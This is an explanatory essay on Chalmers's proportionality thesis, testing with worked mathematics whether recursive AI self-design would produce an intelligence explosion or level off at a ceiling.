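# The proportionality thesis: does more intelligence bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems?

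## What is the proportionality thesis, and where does it come from?

The proportionality thesis is the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and one AI system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best successor it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. The gains therefore need not shrink as each machine designs the next. The philosopher David Chalmers named the thesis in *The Singularity* (2010) while examining an older idea, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, until intelligence rises far above the human level. He found that this idea depends heavily on the thesis.

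An intelligence measure, G, gives every system a positive number, which is higher for more intelligent systems. A system's design capacity, G′, is the highest value of G it can build into another system. A generation is one cycle in which a system produces a better successor.

Suppose a system with G = 100 can build systems up to G = 110, and it builds one at 110. The new system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, so if the thesis holds, its design capacity is at least 10% higher too, and it can build a system with a G of at least 121. A system at 121 can then build one at 133.1, and so on. The gains grow in points of G, from 10 to 11 to 12.1, but each is a 10% increase, and "proportionate" refers to the percentage.

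### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about fifty years older than the proportionality thesis. The statistician I. J. Good returned to it repeatedly. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had, and guessed that this would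 happen in 1978.

The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argues that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

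By Good's definition, a machine that is better than humans at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. Chalmers reasons that such a machine can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

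This yields a sequence in which every machine is better than the one before, but it leaves open by how much. If the system at 110 can build only up to 115, it is still a better designer than its maker, which could reach only 110. It also still builds something more intelligent than itself, so Good's reasoning holds. But the gain has dropped from 10% to about 4.5%, and if the gains keep dropping like that, the machines may improve forever without getting very far. An explosion requires the gains to be large enough, and Good has no premise about how large that is. In place of one, he wrote "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1962 and 1965.

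Good did make one guess about how much intelligence extra spending would bring. He thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, a machine at double the cost could be ultraintelligent. This guess doesn't directly address how much better a more intelligent machine would be at designing machines, which determines whether the process continues after the first machine.

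The gap in Good's argument is easy to see in a parody, which Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, credits to a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, someone better at teaching than every existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would then unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The wording is Good's with the nouns changed, yet few people would expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests two places where the parody may fail. People may be unable to produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially near the limits of what a brain can do. A defender of Good can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects. That may be true, but the defence then rests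 on facts about AI design rather than on the form of Good's argument.

### The step that Chalmers exposed

Chalmers sets the argument out in numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+ because most ways of producing AI, including machine learning, can be improved further once they work. His step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good and relies on the proportionality thesis.

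Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI1 and its maker AI0. He counts a gain in intelligence as significant if it is at least as large as the difference between the two. His argument requires every machine in the line to create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. Much of what he needs is true by definition, or follows if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build successors, stops the machines from doing what they are capable of. The substantive claim is that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its maker could create. Chalmers says the "most crucial assumption" of the argument lies in this claim. He calls it a proportionality thesis, on which increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

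If the thesis holds, we can calculate how many generations of AI it would take to reach superintelligence. Chalmers uses a hundred times human intelligence as an illustrative threshold. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it. Without the thesis, slightly superhuman AI could exist and keep producing better successors without ever reaching superintelligence.

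Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps an opponent's most promising line, and he listed three ways in which it might fail:

1. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Close to the limit, even a superb designer has little or nothing better left to build.
2. Returns may diminish. Beyond a certain point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.
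3. Intelligence may correlate poorly with design capacity. A system could outthink its maker on most subjects and be no better at building AI.

He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. Good had touched on the first two possibilities in 1962. He said machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", leaving machines that were wonderful at retrieving information but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note, he also wondered whether a real or artificial brain with too many neurons would run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. If so, bigger machines might bring disappointing gains. Good raised this idea to explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but found other explanations more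 acceptable.

Chalmers had identified the proportionality thesis as a weak point in his argument, but none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper focused on it. In his 2012 reply he called this "a mild disappointment", and he was inclined to think that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every step to be at least a fixed size. This is a correct reading of his argument, but he needs the thesis to justify assuming steps of that size, and he accepts that a critic may still question it.

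Part of the explanation is that critics, as Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, tended to attack the concept of general intelligence or to deny that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad grants the concept and the timeline for the sake of argument and disputes the growth assumptions, including the proportionality thesis. On the other side, *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, responds to recent sceptics with a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth should occur.

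### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of this later dispute is about which kind of growth to expect. Here are three quantities that each start at 10 and gain 2 in the first step.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 20.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 24.9 | 60 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, so the percentage gain falls, here from 20% to 11%. Exponential growth adds the same percentage at every step, here 20%, so the amount added rises. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises too: 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 100%. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 60/(6 − t), where t is the step, and it has no finite value at step 6, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is accelerating, or super-exponential,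 growth. Exponential growth is not accelerating in this sense, even though its absolute gains keep getting larger.

If the thesis holds, and the first designer can build something more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows at least exponentially in the number of generations. Its growth over time depends on how long each generation takes, so even exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, whereas intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. The thesis could therefore be true even if nothing Good would have called an explosion happened for centuries. Chalmers argues for rapid growth by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

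Most writers on the subject have had faster-than-exponential growth in mind. Thorstad's example is the model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Growth like that is hard to sustain if generations cannot keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI as improving by a constant factor each generation, much as the thesis would have it, but the time per generation probably has a minimum. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as improving the software wrapped around an AI model. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at AI research, so their gains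 would probably level off early if the slower loops made no progress.

The table also shows why early results reveal little about later growth. The three columns are identical after one step and stand at 14, 14.4 and 15 after two, a difference too small to detect given any realistic error in measuring intelligence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, similarly argues that real AI systems could get better at improving AI over a few generations without this leading to sustained acceleration.

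## What exactly must the thesis say for the argument to work?

Chalmers worded the proportionality thesis in several ways, and some versions require much more than others. In his main 2010 argument, he measures a gain in intelligence in points. AI0, the first designer in the chain, builds AI1, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. If AI0 is at 100 and AI1 is at 110, δ is 10 points. Under the thesis, a machine at least 10 points more intelligent than its maker can then build something at least 10 points more intelligent than anything its maker could build. Intelligence goes 100, 110, 120, 130 and keeps rising by 10 points at each step, which is linear growth. The percentage gain shrinks each time, so "proportionate" is a strange word for this version.

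Chalmers noticed that someone could still object that increases by δ might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++, however many there are. With ordinary numbers they must, since steps of 10 points take intelligence from 100 to 10,000 in 990 generations. But Alexander (2019) points out in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that this is a fact about numbers rather than about intelligence. Suppose a master agent spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If every significant step is worth at least one point, no scale of ordinary numbers can represent this. Ordinal numbers can, because they continue past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1. A series that climbs from 0 by one forever stays below ω.

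Chalmers answers the objection by suggesting that we read δ as a ratio and define superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. In the example, δ becomes 1.1, and repeatedly multiplying by 1.1 eventually exceeds any fixed multiple. We would still need to show that a system with a hundred times the human score deserves to be called superintelligent, which depends on the scale we use, since scales can be stretched.

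In his 2012 reply, Chalmers limits the thesis to some class of systems and says that raising a designer's intelligence by δ also raises the intelligence of what it can design by δ. Here δ could be a number of points or a ratio. The formal version, in the third section of his 2010 paper, uses ratios.

### The formal version and the induction

Take any two systems, a and b, where a is the more intelligent, so that G(a) > G(b). In Chalmers's terms, G "strictly tracks" G′ if in every such case

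G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If a is three times as intelligent as b, for example, its design capacity is at least three times as high. The inequality is easier to picture when rearranged as G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b). G′/G is the factor by which the best system that a system can design exceeds it in intelligence. Under the thesis, this factor never falls as intelligence rises.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh's complaint that believers in the singularity confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve that intelligence. The formal version separates the two, using G for the first and G′ for the second. But it also includes the claim that they rise together, and the definitions give no reason to believe this.

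The induction goes as follows:

1. Let AI0 be us, and assume that we can build something more intelligent than ourselves: G′(AI0) > G(AI0).
2. We build such a system, AI1. Let δ = G(AI1)/G(AI0), which is greater than 1.
3. By strict tracking, AI1's design capacity exceeds ours by at least the same factor: G′(AI1) ≥ δ·G′(AI0).
4. We built AI1, so it cannot be more intelligent than the best system we can build: G′(AI0) ≥ G(AI1).
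5. From 3 and 4, G′(AI1) ≥ δ·G(AI1). So AI1 can build a system, AI2, with G(AI2) ≥ δ·G(AI1).
6. The same reasoning applies to AI2 and AI1, then to AI3 and AI2, and so on. For every n, G(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ·G(AIₙ).

After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times ours, and since δ is greater than 1, this eventually passes any finite level.

Each step in the proof from what a system can build to what it does build assumes that nothing gets in the way. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters". Examples are a war, a ban, a shortage of resources, or machines with no inclination to build successors. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational.

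In a footnote he concedes that the line between lacking a capacity and being in the wrong circumstances to use it is blurry, and that a resource limit could fall on either side. He says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a lot for testing the thesis. Suppose each generation needs ten times as many chips as the last, and the chips run out. If a system's design capacity depends on the chips it has, design capacity has stopped rising and the thesis is false. If a lack of chips is an unfavourable circumstance instead, the thesis may be true and a defeater has stopped the explosion. A claim about G′ is therefore incomplete until we know what resources the designer has.

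### The takeoff condition

For intelligence to rise, the argument needs the takeoff condition as well as the thesis. This condition, step 1 of the proof, says that the starting designer can build something more intelligent than itself. The thesis can be true when the condition is false. Suppose the most intelligent system that any designer can build is 0.9 times as intelligent as the designer. A designer that is 10% more intelligent than another then has a design capacity exactly 10% higher, so the thesis is true. But a designer with an intelligence of 100 builds a system at 90, which builds one at 81, which builds one at 72.9.

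The table compares four rules for design capacity, each starting with a designer at 100. "Points version" means that a gain in G brings a gain of at least as many points in G′. "Ratio version" means strict tracking.

| Design capacity | Points version | Ratio version | Takeoff condition at 100 | Next three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G′ = 1.1 × G | true | true | true | 110, 121, 133.1 |
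| G′ = G + 10 | true | false | true | 110, 120, 130 |
| G′ = 0.9 × G | false | true | false | 90, 81, 72.9 |
| G′ = 60 + G/2 | false | false | true | 110, 115, 117.5 |

In the last row, each machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none passes 120. In the second row, intelligence rises without limit even though the ratio version fails. Strict tracking and the takeoff condition are together sufficient for this, but strict tracking isn't necessary.

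The takeoff condition is easy to leave out. Thorstad writes that if the thesis is true, each successive AI system should be at least as much of an improvement as the one before, but this doesn't follow in the third row. *The Singularity May Be Near* quotes a more careful summary, which begins with the assumption that AI0 can produce a slightly more capable AI1.

The condition may also hold for some designers and not for others. Under the thesis, the factor G′/G can rise with intelligence, so it could be 0.95 at an intelligence of 100 and 1.05 at 200. A designer at 200 could then start an explosion, but a designer at 100 could build only systems worse than itself and would never get to 200. If humans are in the position of the designer at 100, the result is what Chalmers calls "failure of takeoff". He also allows that the process could start with a system far below the human level that can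 improve itself, but he thinks humans are the clearest candidates for a starting point.

Whether we meet the condition depends on how we make intelligent systems. People have always made human-level intelligence by having children, and this has never led to a takeoff because we don't know how to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Brain emulation, or copying a brain's workings in a computer, has a similar limitation, because making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers puts more weight on programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, which people can usually keep improving. An opponent could reply that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level, but that would be quite a coincidence, and Chalmers finds it implausible.

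However, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a proof that the condition fails on one measure for an idealized designer working alone. The measure uses a family of computer programs that stand for ordinal numbers. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. A program belongs to the family if all its outputs do, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for. A system's score is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it knows to be in the family.

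Suppose a system X builds a system Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that everything Y knows is true. X can write a program, P, that prints every member of the family that Y would ever name. Since X knows that Y names only true members, X also knows that P belongs to the family. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything Y can name, which is Y's score. X can name P, so X's score is higher than Y's. A descending series of ordinals is always finite, so a line of such designers, each working alone, must end.

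In 2019 Alexander presented this kind of result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The 2020 paper suggests that two designers who trust each other could get around it by each writing part of the code and keeping that part secret from the other, so that neither knows all of it.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. A system that prints an exact copy of itself has built something with its own score, so it cannot know that the copy is truthful. Developers who train an AI model can inspect its code, but they are far from being able to prove that everything it believes is true. Y may also be faster than X and better at solving problems, despite its lower score. I don't expect the theorem to hold back real AI development, but it clearly shows that the takeoff condition can fail for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns.

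Chalmers answered a cruder argument of this type from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who held that machines equivalent to ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that a single computational class can include many levels of intelligence. If humans are in the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes both mice and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the limit of the intelligence possible within it.

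### Weaker versions and what they cost

The formal thesis covers every system in the line of descent and gains of every size. Chalmers accepts that one might reasonably doubt it "across all possible systems and all the way to infinity", but he points out that a weaker version is enough for the argument.

One option is to restrict the thesis to a class of systems, such as AI systems with a particular architecture. The argument can then work even if the thesis is false of brains and every other kind of AI. We must be able to build a member of the class that is more intelligent than any human, and each member must be able to build a better member. But step 3 of the induction compares AI1 with us, and we don't belong to the class, so the fact that we built something more intelligent than ourselves no longer implies that AI1 can do the same. That needs a separate argument. The class must also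 have enough room for improvement. If the architecture reaches its limit, its best member may be able to design a better system of another kind, but the restricted thesis doesn't cover what happens after that.

We can also assert the thesis for a single value of δ. If δ is 1.1, we claim only that a system at least 10% more intelligent than its maker has at least 10% more design capacity. The argument then works even if a gain of 0.1% does not always bring another 0.1%. But the first system we build must be at least 10% more intelligent than we are, whereas with the full thesis any improvement is enough to start the process.

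The smaller the gain in each generation, the more generations the thesis has to hold for. A hundredfold rise in intelligence takes n generations, where n is the smallest whole number for which δⁿ is at least 100. This gives 7 generations if intelligence doubles each time, 49 if it rises by 10%, and 463 if it rises by 1%. Under Chalmers's third restriction, the thesis need only hold until the machines are superintelligent. He suggests a limit of 100 generations as an example, and a hundredfold rise within that limit requires each generation to be at least 4.7% more intelligent than the last.

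Of the three options, limiting the number of generations seems to me to give up the least. It drops the conclusion that intelligence would pass every finite level, which was never plausible in a universe with finite resources, and keeps the conclusion that people care about. The critic can no longer just say that returns must diminish eventually, and has to show that they diminish before the hundredfold mark. The defender now has to say roughly how far away superintelligence is and defend the thesis over that whole range.

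*Rebooting the Singularity* takes a similar approach to the singularity hypothesis as a whole, arguing that a weak version is much easier to defend than a strong one but nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### Leaving out intelligence

So far the argument has depended on intelligence being a single, measurable thing. Some researchers deny that it is. Others accept that human mental abilities correlate closely enough to justify talk of general intelligence, but doubt that the same correlations hold in machines. Chalmers therefore reformulates the argument with two capacities, G and H, where the original used intelligence for both. G is now any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning it satisfies both the takeoff condition and strict tracking. H is a capacity we care about that rises when G does.

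His example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific reasoning ability. It is not unreasonable to think that we can write a program that is better at programming than we are, and that this program could then write a better one. If that reasoning ability rises with programming ability, it will also rise from one program to the next.

Thorstad agrees that another term could replace "intelligence", but the thesis must then measure the same capacity in both the designer and the system it designs. If that capacity is programming ability, better programmers must write software that is itself better at programming, by at least the same proportion. Evidence that they write more impressive software is not enough.

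The link between G and H can be much weaker than the link between G and G′. Chalmers requires only "loose tracking", which means that for any level of H, there must be some possible level of G above which every system has more than that much H. H does not have to rise in proportion to G. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows by 10% each generation, that takes 73 generations instead of 49.

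But loose tracking allows much slower growth in H than this. Suppose H goes up by one point each time G goes up tenfold. If G grows by 10% a generation, each point of H takes about 24 generations, and a rise in H from 2 to 200 takes 4,784. G explodes in this example, but H grows only linearly, although it eventually passes every level. Chalmers's claim that H will explode along with G therefore needs a tighter link between the two than the formal argument provides, if "explode" has its ordinary meaning.

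The link could also be missing altogether. Some abilities have a maximum: a player who never loses at noughts and crosses cannot get better at avoiding defeat, however good they become at programming. There may also be systems with enormous programming ability and no talent for H, and loose tracking allows no such exceptions above the required level of G. Chalmers suggests that an explosion in programming ability might leave behind abilities such as solving scientific or social problems, waging war and making peace. He leaves open how closely such abilities correlate, but suspects that enough of them do to make an explosion interesting.

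He has some ways to repair a weak link. The correlation need only hold within one type of system, as long as systems of that type can go on producing better ones. G and H might also amplify each other, so neither has to amplify itself alone. For instance, beyond some point, programming ability and skill in choosing experiments might each be useless for AI research without the other. This makes the argument more flexible, but its defender has to show that both capacities keep rising.

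Finally, G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. Chalmers's example is happiness. We have little reason to expect better designers to be happier, but they may well be better at creating happy systems. Those systems could contribute nothing to the next generation of designers. But happiness then increases only if the designers choose to create happy systems, which no amount of design capacity guarantees.

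## Could the gains shrink and add up to a ceiling?

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the one before: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, and the series never ends. But if the starting level is 1, intelligence rises to 1.1, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, approaching a ceiling of about 1.214 that it never passes, however many generations follow.

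Intelligence can grow without a ceiling even if the gains shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The first two gains are the same as in Chalmers's series, and the later ones also shrink towards zero, but intelligence eventually passes every finite level. The table gives intelligence as a multiple of its starting level.

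| Generation | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.184 | 1.194 |
| 4 | 1.199 | 1.223 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.330 |
| 100 | 1.214 | 1.667 |
| 1,000 | 1.214 | 2.097 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.214 | 4.185 |

### Which shrinking gains have a ceiling

Write g(n) for the gain at generation n, as a fraction, so that a 10% gain is 0.1. Intelligence is then the starting level multiplied by (1 + g(1)), then by (1 + g(2)), and so on. If all the gains are positive, this product stays finite exactly when the sum g(1) + g(2) + g(3) + … is finite. The University of Vermont's *Math 242 Notes 12* (2021), a set of lecture notes, includes a short proof, which rests on two inequalities:

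- The product is at least as large as the sum. Multiplying out (1 + g(1))(1 + g(2)), for example, gives 1 + g(1) + g(2) plus a further positive term. So if the sum is infinite, the product is too.
- The product is never larger than e raised to the power of the sum, because 1 + x is never larger than eˣ. So if the sum is finite, the product is too.

In Chalmers's series, the gains are 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which add up to 0.2, so the ceiling is at most e^0.2, or about 1.221. In the other series, the gains add up to 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which is infinite. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, and so do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight terms after those, and so on forever.

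By the second inequality, a hundredfold rise also requires gains that add up to at least 4.6, or 460 percentage points, since e^4.6 is about 100. Gains that halve each time add up to only twice the first gain, so the first one would have to be very large. Reaching a hundredfold rise this way would take a first gain of about 450%, which means that the first machine would have to be five and a half times as intelligent as its maker.

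The rule assumes that no generation is less intelligent than the one before it. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves intelligence 1% lower, even though the two percentages add up to zero. When losses are possible, we have to add up the logarithms of 1 + g(n) instead of the gains themselves, which is the general test in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Infinite product*.

### Growth without a ceiling can be useless

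Growth with no ceiling may still be far too slow to matter. MaRDI's *DLMF:5.11.E12*, an entry in an online catalogue of formulas, gives an approximation for gamma functions, which extend factorials to fractions. We can use it to calculate that if the nth generation gains 10%/n, intelligence after n generations is about n^0.1/0.951 times its starting level. Intelligence takes about 620 generations to double, and each further doubling multiplies the total number of generations needed by 1,024. A hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation per second, this would be almost 2 trillion years, or about 140 times the age of the universe.

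The number of generations needed depends heavily on the size of the first gain. If the gains are 50%, 25%, 16.7% and so on, a hundredfold rise takes about 7,850 generations. If they are 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, it takes only 99, because each generation adds an amount equal to the starting level.

Now suppose we divide 10% by n^1.01 instead of n, so that the gains shrink very slightly faster. Their sum is now finite, so intelligence has a ceiling, at about 23,000 times the starting level. A hundredfold rise is well below that ceiling but takes more than 10²⁶ generations. The two series are almost identical, but only the second has a ceiling, and neither produces superintelligence in any period that matters to us. Whether a ceiling exists is therefore a poor guide to whether superintelligence will arrive.

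### How design capacity could produce a ceiling

So far the gains have come from a list of numbers. A simple rule for design capacity can produce much the same list. Suppose that

G′ = c × G^q

Here c is the best system that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build, and q measures how strongly design capacity responds to intelligence. If q is 0.5, a designer with four times the intelligence has only twice the design capacity.

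With c = 1.1, q = 0.5 and a starting level of 1, successive systems reach levels of 1.1, 1.154, 1.182 and 1.196. The gains are 10%, 4.9%, 2.4% and 1.2%, very close to Chalmers's series. His numbers are therefore roughly what we'd get if design capacity rose with the square root of intelligence.

The ceiling is the level at which the best system a designer can build is only its equal. Solving G = c × G^q for G gives c^(1/(1−q)), which here is 1.1², or 1.21. The takeoff condition holds below this level but fails once it is reached. The process ends at the same level wherever it starts. A designer at 0.5 would make a first gain of 56% and then approach 1.21 from below like the others, while the best system a designer at 2 could build would be at 1.56.

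In this model the proportionality thesis is true if q is at least 1 and false otherwise. When q is below 1, how far the process gets depends heavily on how far below 1 q is. In the table, c is always 1.1.

| q | Extra design capacity from 10% more intelligence | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 6.7 |
| 0.98 | 9.8% | 117 |
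| 0.99 | 9.9% | 13,781 |
| 1 | 10% | none |

If superintelligence is a hundred times the starting level, the process falls far short of it when q is 0.95 and reaches it when q is 0.98, though the thesis is false in both cases. At 0.98, diminishing returns only delay superintelligence: a hundredfold rise takes 168 generations instead of the 49 it takes when every gain is 10%. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring design capacity well enough to tell a 9.5% gain from a 9.8% gain, and the figures also depend on the scale we choose for G.

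### What would rule a ceiling out

A fixed minimum percentage gain per generation would be enough to rule out a ceiling. If every generation is at least 1% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows at least exponentially. The thesis and the takeoff condition together supply such a minimum, since they imply that no later percentage gain is smaller than the first.

The gains can shrink without creating a ceiling, as long as their sum is infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls an equivalent requirement the boundlessness condition, and points out that adding 1 point of intelligence, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on is enough to meet it. This condition is weaker than the proportionality thesis and easier to defend, but it permits the series that takes 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. A defender who relies on it can still argue that there is no ceiling, but may no longer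 be able to argue that superintelligence will follow.

The argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on either condition, as long as any ceiling is above the level of superintelligence and the gains stay large enough to reach that level in a reasonable number of generations.

### McDermott's objection

McDermott objects that steps "exponentially smaller than the previous one" reach a limit, and his mathematics is right. The word "exponentially" matters because gains that merely shrink can still add up without limit, but if each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, the total is always finite.

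Chalmers's reply relies on his definitions. A machine counts as AIₙ₊₁, the next in the line, only if it is more intelligent than its maker by at least δ. If δ is 10 points, AI₁ is at 110, and the best machine AI₁ can build is at 115, that machine is more intelligent than AI₁ but does not count as AI₂.

This answers McDermott's objection as he worded it, but the definitions don't guarantee that there will be a next machine. In the example there is no AI2, so the sequence stops at AI1. McDermott could restate his objection by doubting the premise that whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers derives that premise from the proportionality thesis. The dispute is then about whether the next machine will exist instead of how large the steps are, but the underlying question about design capacity is the same.

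Choosing a smaller δ doesn't help much. If we count any gain of at least 1%, only the first four machines in Chalmers's series of diminishing returns qualify, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. If the nth gain is 10%/n instead, the first ten qualify. Intelligence in this second series grows without limit even though the gains eventually fall below 1%, so requiring a fixed minimum gain is stricter than requiring unlimited growth.

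McDermott also objected that nobody can extend a method of building AI without limit. Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to AI+, which takes only a small extension. Beyond AI+, he expects systems' greater intelligence to let them keep finding new and better methods. This hope is reasonable and fits the history of technology, in which new methods have often replaced exhausted ones. But it assumes that design capacity keeps rising with intelligence, which anyone who doubts the thesis will dispute.

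### Where a ceiling could lie

Ord lists six places where progress might level off:

1. Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
2. Intelligence per unit of resources. Once the hardware and algorithms are as good as possible, further progress may require more matter and energy. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
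3. The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
4. The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make far worse use of computing power than some other kind of system.
5. Training data. Existing data contain little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words, and AI systems may be unable to collect enough of what is missing.
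6. The starting system. Some limitation of the first AI may stall the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

A ceiling set by the nature of intelligence would matter little to the argument if it were far above the human level. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data could be much lower. A good enough designer might get past these limits by switching technologies, as engineers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. An AI that can improve neural networks but can't invent an alternative would be stuck with their limits. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could end well below the limits of intelligence, in which case it would be a mistake to picture the result as perfectly rational. Different explosions might also end at different levels, whereas in the fixed-point model above, every starting designer approaches the same level.

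Progress could slow down near a ceiling for two reasons. The system may have little left to improve, or its own size and complexity may be holding it back. The second problem could stop progress long before the system was close to optimal. Good's worry about brains with too many neurons was of this kind. Economists' growth models of research usually include neither effect. In those models, diminishing returns can slow growth to any degree but never stop it. Ord regards this as a result of the simple equations rather than a finding about research, and he notes that slightly more flexible equations easily produce ceilings.

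Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they run out of resources such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and expects those systems to find further sources. This only postpones the limit, but his argument requires only that the limit come after enough generations.

### Are humans close to the limit?

Chalmers thinks humans are probably far below any upper limit on intelligence. The laws of physics and computation may well impose one, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. In his 2012 reply, he adds that the space of possible computations is vast, and that evolution's undirected search is unlikely to have come close to exhausting it.

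McDermott accepts part of this, agreeing that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers goes a little further and says it would be surprising if the two were even close. The minimum is a good point of comparison for humans because we built civilisations fairly soon, in evolutionary terms, after we became capable of it, so we are probably nearer the minimum than the maximum.

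This seems a strong argument that much more intelligent systems are possible, but a weaker one that a chain of designers would reach them, because the steps could be small even if the ceiling is far above us. If the gains follow the series 10%/n, there is no ceiling at all, but progress still takes trillions of years. The argument also has little bearing on the nearer limits in Ord's list, since evolution may have left enormous room for improvement that silicon chips and neural networks can't exploit.

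Progress could also stop at a local maximum, a design that any small change would make less intelligent, even though much more intelligent designs are possible. A designer who makes small changes and keeps the ones that help may get stuck at such a design.

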